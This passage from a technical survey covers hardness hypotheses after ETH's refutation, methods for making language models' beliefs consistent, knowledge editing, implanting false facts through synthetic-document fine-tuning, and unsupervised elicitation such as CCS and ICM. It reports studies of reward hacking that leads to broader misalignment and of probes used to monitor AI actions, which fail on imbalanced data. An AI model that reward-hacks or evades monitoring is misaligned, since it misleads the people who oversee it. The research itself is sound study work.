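| Finding a clique of size k among n points takes a power of n that grows in proportion to k | Also follows from a newer hypothesis about cliques | Open |
| Finding a round trip through all n points of a planar network takes time exponential in √n | An older, weaker hypothesis gives nearly the same bound | Without support from ETH, but a slightly weaker version remains plausible |

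The first claim is false because a fast method for 3-SAT also solves any problem that translates into it without adding too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, the search for a group of points with no links between them, among these problems. Swapping links and missing links turns it into the search for a *clique*, a group of points that are all linked to one another. Some other problems need too many variables when translated into 3-SAT. Fortnow notes that, for this reason, the new algorithm does nothing for the travelling salesman problem.

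If several problems are equivalent, a faster method for one gives faster methods for the others, much as a verdict on one claim carries over to claims joined to it by "same" relations. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n integers add up to zero, and researchers had conjectured that no method could solve it in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Anthropic found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM, and all of them now have faster methods too. The improvement is small, since for a million integers n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², even before allowing for constants.

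Other results have new support. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, or SH, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, SH rules out only algorithms whose exponent is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they do not refute it. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old proofs work with SH in place of ETH if the exponent in the conclusion is slightly smaller. For round trips in planar networks, for example, SH rules out algorithms with an exponent of n^0.49 but not √n/log n.

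SH follows from ETH, so an AGM belief set that contained ETH would also have contained SH, and could have kept it after ETH was refuted. A belief base would have kept SH only if somebody had a separate reason to believe it. SH has its own history, but much of the evidence for it is the same decades of failed attempts that once seemed to support ETH.

SH is too weak to recover bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several of these from the assumption in the title, which is that no algorithm can find cliques of size k in F(k) × n^c steps, where F is any computable function and the power c is the same for every k. This assumption does not restore the old claim that the power must grow in proportion to k. Molter explains that a hypothesis Szeider has proposed about cliques in square grids does restore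 it. Researchers could once derive that hypothesis from ETH, but would now have to assume it.

In these cases, a truth maintenance system would delete ETH from the labels and keep every conclusion that has another justification. Researchers can do much the same by hand because their theorems state which hypotheses they assume. This would be far harder in a field where people had repeated the conclusions without the hypotheses behind them.

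The refutation has had no direct effect on practical computing. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071, a figure with more than 39,000 digits, so it is no faster than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds without assuming any hypothesis. Such proofs exist for restricted kinds of computation, but proofs for general computers are far beyond current techniques.

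## Making a language model's beliefs follow from the facts it is given

After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers could work out which results had lost their support, because each theorem states its assumptions. A language model has no record of which assumptions its answers depend on, so correcting one answer can leave related answers unchanged. Its answers can also conflict before anyone corrects them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless and that plants produce oxygen, but also that the gas plants produce is green.

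In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Some researchers use a separate program to make a model's answers consistent. Others train the model itself so that learning a new fact also changes the answers that depend on it.

### Repairing answers from outside

BeliefBank stores a model's answers outside the model and revises them there. Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and recorded its confidence in each answer. They also supplied 2,612 rules, mostly from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Some rules are implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and others make two categories mutually exclusive. A solver then looks for the best set of answers, treating both Macaw's answers and the rules as soft constraints. The penalty for overriding an answer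 depends on Macaw's confidence in it.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that needs no prepared rules. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, predicts how the first model's answers are related. Suppose the first model's top-ranked answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. The second model detects a contradiction, and the solver can switch the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

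If ConCoRD gives answers and relations equal weight, overriding an answer with confidence p adds a penalty of log(p/(1 − p)), and breaking a relation with confidence r adds a penalty of log(1/(1 − r)). Suppose a model answers that a whale is a mammal, is a fish, and has no gills. Only the second answer is wrong. The relations are that no mammal is a fish and that every fish has gills. Each relation has 95% confidence, so breaking it adds a penalty of about 3.0. The model is 80% confident that whales have no gills. The table compares the total penalties for two sets of confidences in the other two answers.

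| Final answers | Mammal 95%, fish 70% | Mammal 70%, fish 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal, fish, no gills (unchanged) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mammal, not a fish, no gills | **0.8** | 2.9 |
| Not a mammal, fish, gills | 4.3 | **2.2** |
| Not a mammal, fish, no gills | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Mammal, fish, gills | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The solver corrects the error with the first set of confidences, but with the second it keeps the wrong answer and changes both right ones. Both results satisfy both relations, so they are equally consistent. An anchor fact would prevent the second outcome. If somebody had checked that whales have no gills, the solver could not change that answer, and the correct set would have the lowest remaining penalty, 2.9.

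BeliefBank's solver made both correct and incorrect changes to Macaw's answers. Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". But it also changed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Macaw had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several rules treated such features as weak evidence that an animal is a cat. The combined penalty for breaking these rules outweighed the penalty for breaking a strong rule against that conclusion.

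### Accuracy and consistency

Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy by F1 and consistency by the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. A rule is applicable if the system accepts its "if" part. They also tested putting earlier answers before a new question as reminders. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but gave the right answer after the reminder that swallows are not fish.

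| Method | Accuracy (F1, %) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen using the rules | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Random reminders made the answers more accurate but not more consistent. The solver improved both, and its effect on accuracy grew as it had more answers to compare, from about 3 points after the first tenth of the questions to more than 16 after all of them.

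The test conditions favoured the solver. Macaw recognised about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true, so most of its errors were accepting false claims, which the solver could reject. The researchers also labelled some facts by hand and inferred the other labels from the same rules that the solver used, so the accuracy score partly measures agreement with those rules.

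In a brief test of anchor facts, a person corrected all the wrong answers (six on average) that remained after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting gains from the corrected answers. The corrections therefore carried over slightly to other claims.

Mitchell and colleagues used BeliefBank's data to compare guessed relations with the prepared rules. The scores for Macaw alone differ from those in the 2021 experiment, so only comparisons within this table are reliable.

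| | Macaw alone | Guessed relations | Prepared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Macaw, accuracy (F1, %) | 83.1 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Smaller Macaw, consistency (%) | 83.5 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Larger Macaw, accuracy (F1, %) | 85.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Larger Macaw, consistency (%) | 87.1 | 94.7 | 93.6 |

Guessed relations gave more accurate answers than the prepared rules for both models. ConCoRD discards relations below a confidence threshold, which may have removed some that would have made the answers worse. The prepared rules gave slightly higher consistency for the smaller model.

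ConCoRD also had to correct a problem that affects Markov logic. If a claim has many consequences, a few wrong answers among them can make the solver reject the claim, even when most are right. Mitchell and colleagues gave accepting both a claim and its consequence a better score than satisfying the implication by rejecting the claim. This consistently improved the results.

In another experiment, the researchers supplied an anchor fact directly. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, they took a sentence from a document containing the answer, fixed it as true, and had the solver choose among four candidate answers. For a question about Australia's first capital, a sentence about Melbourne's role after 1901 correctly changed the answer from Canberra to Melbourne. But overall, the largest model's F1 rose only from 0.332 to 0.351, while always choosing the best candidate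 would have given 0.423. A correct anchor fact helps only if the second model recognises how it relates to the candidates, and these sentences were more complex than BeliefBank's simple claims.

### Training a model on consequences

A solver leaves the model unchanged, whereas deductive closure training adds a fact's consequences to the training data. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) start with seed statements and ask the model to write others that follow from them or contradict them. If the seeds come from a trusted source, the procedure treats them as true and discards statements inconsistent with them. If the model wrote the seeds, the procedure looks for the most probable consistent set and can reject a seed. The researchers then train the model on the resulting statements.

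They tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. With only a few examples in its prompt, the model judged 71.7% of the claims correctly. Training on 20 labelled claims raised this to 77.2%, and training on statements generated from the true ones raised it to 80.6%. The method reached 83.5% with no supplied labels, but only 77.5% when they also left out the consistency step. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

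Some of the claims came in contradictory pairs, for example that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs and judged both correctly in 36.8%. After training without supplied labels, it accepted both in 19.2% and judged both correctly in 49.6%. When trained on contradictions but not implications, it accepted both in fewer pairs (12.0%) but also judged both correctly in slightly fewer (47.6%).

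The method also reduced the *reversal curse*. A model trained on the statement that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence often can't answer who Karen Lawrence's child is. Accuracy on such reversed questions was 2.2% after ordinary training and 48.3% after Deductive Closure Training. For facts linking people to descriptions, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other. Part of the gain came from training on the answers, because the model had reversed 22% of the statements about parents while generating training data.

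Errors in model-generated relations are a weakness of this approach. When Akyürek and colleagues inspected 100 generated implications and contradictions, only 74 were valid. After the model checked its own work, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid. The check raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it discarded 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

In tests with newly inserted facts, most of the implications the model generated were plausible, but only about a third strictly followed from the facts. For example, given the invented fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model inferred that he was born there. Training the model on such implications adds its guesses to its beliefs, much as NELL's promotions did.

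Another approach puts the rules into the training objective. *Semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, calculated from the model's probability for each claim. If claims A and B are independent and have probabilities a and b, the rule "A implies B" holds with probability 1 − a(1 − b). For a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is 0.37, and the loss is about 1.0.

Training can reduce the loss by making B more probable or A less probable, so the rule alone doesn't determine which claim should change. If A is an anchor fact and a is fixed at 1, the loss becomes −log b, and only raising b reduces it. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) builds on this idea to try to teach a model some facts and rules in a way that also improves its answers about facts left out of training.

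### Whether an edited fact reaches its consequences

*Model editing* changes a particular fact in a model, usually by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A successful edit should also change whatever depends on that fact. If an edit changes the model's answer about who Britain's prime minister is, for example, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too.

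*MQuAKE* (2023) tests this with questions that take several steps to answer. One part of the benchmark has 1,000 two-step cases, 1,000 three-step cases and 1,000 four-step cases, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). When GPT-J, an early model, was tested on real-world updates, every editing method except ordinary fine-tuning stored the new facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-step questions dropped sharply. Making many edits at once lowered accuracy further. Having the model write out its reasoning helped substantially, which suggests that it could recall the new fact but often failed to use it internally.

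*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a broader benchmark, RippleEdits. It checks whether an edit carries over to its logical consequences and to other names for the same subject, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. Methods that changed the model's weights often failed, and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. Later papers disagree about which category is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst performance on two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread edits, describes logical consequences as the hardest.

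A wrong answer to a two-step question doesn't always mean the edit failed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small, unedited models on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each separate step, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the wording. A typical mistake was to stop at the first step and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

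### What a correct update would be

These benchmarks assume that we know what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 difficulties with editing and its evaluation. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, for instance, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. As in belief revision, logic doesn't determine which existing belief to give up. An edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" also gives no source, so a model has no basis for deciding how strongly to believe it.

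To obtain a definite standard, the researchers created an artificial world in which some facts make others more probable. A person's education, for example, affects the probability of each occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world. They then compared it with a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of an occupation as

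P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school),

where the sum covers all schools. Suppose half of one school's graduates are architects, compared with a tenth of another's. If an edit raises the probability that somebody attended the first school from 5% to 95%, and the second school is the only alternative, the probability that this person is an architect should rise from 12% to 48%.

The model learned every edit. But when an edit should have changed the most probable answer to a related question, the model almost never adopted the new answer, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 97% to 1%. It also often failed to accept the statement that an edited fact "is true". Hase and colleagues note that such a small model lacked some basic logical abilities even before editing, so a larger one might do better. Their test covers consequences that are only probable, which most benchmarks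 leave out.

### Edits in newer models

In 2026, models could still repeat a new fact without using it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes models trained to state a new citizenship for a person. The models could not then name the head of state of that person's country without writing out their reasoning. Shi argues that ordinary training teaches a model to produce the country's name, but naming the head of state requires the model's internal representation of the country. With a method designed to supply that representation, models combined new facts more often than the original model combined facts it already knew, without training on multi-step questions. This suggests that the way training stored the facts caused at least part of the failure.

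How well a model combines facts also depends on where they are stored. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts in a model's original weights, in a small set of added weights and in the prompt. The model effectively combined facts in its original weights with facts in the prompt, in either order, but it combined facts in the added weights poorly with both. This fits the early success of editing through the prompt.

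Models can also fail to combine facts that were not introduced by editing. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports models that correctly answered up to 97% of single-step questions about a held-out group of people. Even when a model could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, it almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

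RippleEdits also remains difficult for *diffusion language models*, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two such models scored 33% and 50% on logical consequences, but these scores come from only nine and eight successful edits.

Updating a model can also make it answer wrongly about facts that should stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are neighbours if they mention the same person, place or thing. They trained four recent open-weight models on false updates, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and then retested the models on questions about other facts that they had answered correctly before. In one test of Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the answers one step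 from the update became wrong, as did 75% of those five steps away.

To limit the damage, the researchers penalised the model for changing its answers to a small set of other questions. The table gives the average share of correct answers that became wrong, across all five distances.

| Answers protected during the update | Became wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8 |
| Random facts | 74.7 |
| Facts whose answers few other facts mention | 71.6 |
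| Facts whose answers many other facts mention | 68.0 |

The choice of protected facts made a difference, but most answers still became wrong. In another test, Zhang and colleagues updated 100 facts at once and checked questions that shared no people, places or things with them. On two benchmarks, about 90% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers still became wrong. This suggests that training had disrupted the model's knowledge more generally, so errors may not have spread mainly along the links between facts. Gemma-4-31B, the largest model tested, lost 77% of its correct answers on one benchmark but only 9% on the other. Much larger models might respond differently.

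### How deeply models believe implanted facts

A model may use a new fact in related answers but give it up when questioned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believed 24 false facts of varying plausibility. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) rather than 350 °F (177 °C). The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakeries and estimate the cost of maintaining bakery equipment. They also challenged the models' beliefs and examined the models' internal activity.

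The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to compare three ways of implanting a fact. Adjusting the weights directly, one short claim at a time, worked poorly throughout. Persuasive prompts changed the model's answers to related questions, but it often abandoned the false fact when challenged. The most successful method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on artificial articles, textbook passages and other documents written as though the fact were true. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary webpages.

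Models trained this way usually used the fact in indirectly related tasks and defended it in debates. However, the researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description that included supporting evidence and possible consequences. As in Deductive Closure Training, the model learned more than the fact itself, so its answers don't show how far the fact would spread from one isolated sentence.

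Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and encouraged it to look for contradictions, but up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on the false beliefs. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F. If an implanted fact is wrong, further reasoning can therefore leave the error in place or build on it.

Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

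The researchers also trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained stricter probes on examples that included implanted facts from other topics. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting some other trace of the artificial documents.

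Training a separate model for each set of facts is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They used documents about thousands of false facts and put the fact each document assumed before it. On simple questions about facts not used in training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

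This rate counts only answers that use the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The original model often used the facts too, but its answers almost always cited the prompt. Much of the increase may therefore come from the new model citing the prompt less often, rather than reasoning from the facts more often. The new model was also more likely to abandon a fact under pressure than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

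A model can state a belief that doesn't affect what it learns later. Models that learn *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in training tasks to get a high score, can also start to behave badly in other situations. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling models during the reward-hacking training that the behaviour was acceptable did prevent this misalignment. They conclude that, at the scales they tested, synthetic documents could predictably add new associations but did not easily override existing ones.

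## Finding a language model's correct answers with few or no labels

Someone has to know a fact to correct it in a model. But on some questions a model may have better information than its users, and its answers may not reflect this because it learned to imitate human writing or to produce answers that human raters like. Researchers have therefore tried to identify a model's correct answers from relations between claims, using few or no verified facts.

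### Contrast-Consistent Search

An early method, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relies on a single relation, which is that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) gives the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal activations. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then estimates p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is right, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is right. Training minimises the average over all questions of

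[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the probability of "yes" is 0.85. Swapping the two values leaves the loss at 0.05 but lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.15. A set of answers and its reversal therefore have the same loss, and choosing between them requires one more bit of information. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one.

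They also suggest how a model might itself supply the bit. If two claims have opposite truth values, then "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. Swapping every true and false label would break these relations, though it would preserve "same" and "opposite". The method works only if the model can judge such combined claims.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each real question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, adding text with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have occurred because the text was unfamiliar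 rather than because it was false.

### Features that fit as well as truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy CCS perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, both terms of the loss are zero if the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that mention an animal, and does the opposite for all others.

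CCS links each claim only to its own negation, so its constraints don't connect one question to another. A thousand yes-or-no questions therefore have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ consistent sets of answers. One bit can decide between a set and its reversal, but it can't choose among the other sets. Which set CCS finds depends on what a simple probe can easily read from the model's activations. The proof shows that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them.

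To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. When they applied CCS to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly, and which feature a probe learned depended on its random starting values.

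In a more realistic test, the text said what a character called Alice thought of each review. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. It may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt, but that is also the wrong feature. With a model trained to follow instructions, a similar pattern appeared only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

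The consistency term may not have contributed much even where CCS worked. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, has no consistency term. Applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it scored 70.1% in Burns and colleagues' tests, only about one percentage point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict.

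Adding more consistency rules might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would exclude Alice's beliefs. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's own predictions as well as logical relations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels with a high score on

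U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

For each example, ICM shows the model all the other labelled examples and computes the probability the model gives to that example's label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the labels' *mutual predictability*. Labels that follow one concept the model has learned score well. But labelling everything "true" can also score well, so ICM needs logical constraints, such as the rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

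In an example from Wen and colleagues, the model has to label four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The four claims have 16 possible labellings. Requiring opposite claims to have opposite labels leaves four. The model's concept of "harmless", learned in pretraining, then favours the labelling in which the second and fourth claims are true and excludes the one with every label flipped.

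There are too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring unlabelled ones with logical links to those already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
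4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first iteration and about 2% at the thousandth, so the search can escape from a poor labelling early on. The third step matters because the penalty for contradictions is weak. When α is 50, a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, and raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 offsets that.

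Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels or used the labels as examples in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that each source of labels produced. *Gold labels* are a benchmark's correct answers. The last column gives the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same task.

| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
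| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on all three tasks that had them. On Alpaca, ICM beat the human labels, but these were fairly noisy because each came from a single annotator, while the test answers were the majority view of four. Five people Wen and colleagues hired for the blog task were right only 60% of the time.

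The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a *reward model*, which scores an assistant's replies during training, and used that to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained another version using a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

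ICM did no better than guessing on a preference that the model had no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues imagined somebody who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM failed even though the sun-based labels were perfectly consistent.

### Consistency or pretraining

ICM may have succeeded because consistency led the search to the truth, or because the model had learned enough in pretraining that the search only had to bring out what it knew. The results on the poems support the second explanation, because consistency alone should have worked as well there as on the other tasks.

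On TruthfulQA, starting ICM with only wrong labels reduced its accuracy only moderately. If ICM mainly spread its first labels to other examples, as constraint propagation does, it should have produced the reversed answers. The information about which answers were true must therefore have come from the model, the only source other than the starting labels.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested ICM's components separately. They gave models a few examples with random labels, which contain no information about the right answers. Across the datasets, this alone produced 53% to 93% of the improvement from using many gold-labelled examples. The models already had most of the knowledge, and the examples presumably helped by showing them what kind of question to answer and in what format.

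Enforcing consistency still helped. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to "A is better than B" and 80% to "B is better than A". Labelling each claim separately marks both as true, so one label must be wrong. Keeping only the more probable claim uses the model's slight preference for B. So an untrained model's answers can look like guesses but still contain information that a constraint can recover. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training models on their own first answers, made consistent in this way, nearly matched training on gold labels.

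Shrivastava and colleagues got the best results by combining consistency with *bootstrapping*, in which a model's answers from one round become the examples in the next. This recovered 83% to 100% of the improvement that gold-labelled examples provide, without directly optimising mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones.

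They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. The rule therefore relied on the correct labels, and one obviously false answer could settle the labels of several less obvious ones. This probably inflated ICM's score, but it doesn't explain how ICM recovered from wrong starting labels, because these relations still hold when every label is reversed.

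When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy, there is no sign that it has peaked and the search should stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why pretraining matters. It treats the search for coherent labels as a way to limit overfitting by favouring labels to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. On this account, the search works best when pretraining has brought the model's probabilities close to the process that produced the data, much as agreement between witnesses is useful only if each has some credibility.

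### Misleading features, rare cases and questions without answers

The early tests had balanced data, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapping, the last as an alternative to ICM that needs less compute.

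They first added misleading features to pairs of maths solutions, each with one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably more prominent in the models' activations than the punctuation or tense.

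Natural data caused similar problems. Canavan and colleagues used prompts that asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods still gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed repairing CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately. This made little difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor problem.

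CCS has particular difficulty with unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "true" version is right and every "false" version is wrong. Subtracting each group's average can then remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the two words. CCS did worse after training only on correct maths solutions. It did no worse after training only on incorrect ones, which is surprising because the same argument applies.

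Safety monitoring data is often imbalanced in this way, because most of what an AI system does is harmless. In one test, the methods ranked sequences of computer commands by how likely they were to be malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method without gold labels for these questions was about equally confident on both. The same researchers' blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. Those labels followed a single concept, so high mutual predictability would not have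 exposed the problem.

A reader of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong post about ICM, got a similar result when they tried the method on moral dilemmas. By the model's own description, it had separated restraint and self-care from assertive, duty-bound action. This is a coherent way to sort the answers, but it doesn't establish which are right.

### Whether labels repair the failures

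Labels from the task itself can repair some of these failures. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on correct labels could still classify the reviews when the text contained "Banana" or Alice's opinion. They measured this on the training examples, so the probe may do worse on new ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for maths questions and trained it to give political opinions a score halfway between true and false. It handled the mixed questions well.

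For tasks beyond human ability, such labels may not exist, so Canavan and colleagues also tried *easy-to-hard training*. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. Results varied by model. For malicious commands, the probe scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. The probe never saw the unbalanced training data, so the imbalance could not affect it. But it did not reliably avoid misleading features, and it was also overconfident about political opinions.

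Canavan and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a probe on both the easy labels and the CCS loss. They also combined up to 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with one another or their accuracy on the easy labels. Some combinations helped on some tasks. For example, combined probes based on principal components were the only ones that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. But none of the combinations worked reliably on all three challenges.

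The number of labels needed depends on whether they have to point to something the model already knows or teach it something new.

| Task | Without correct labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, examples in the prompt | One example with a random label | Less than 1 point better |
| GSM8K, examples in the prompt | About 61% with random labels | About 68% with 16 labels |
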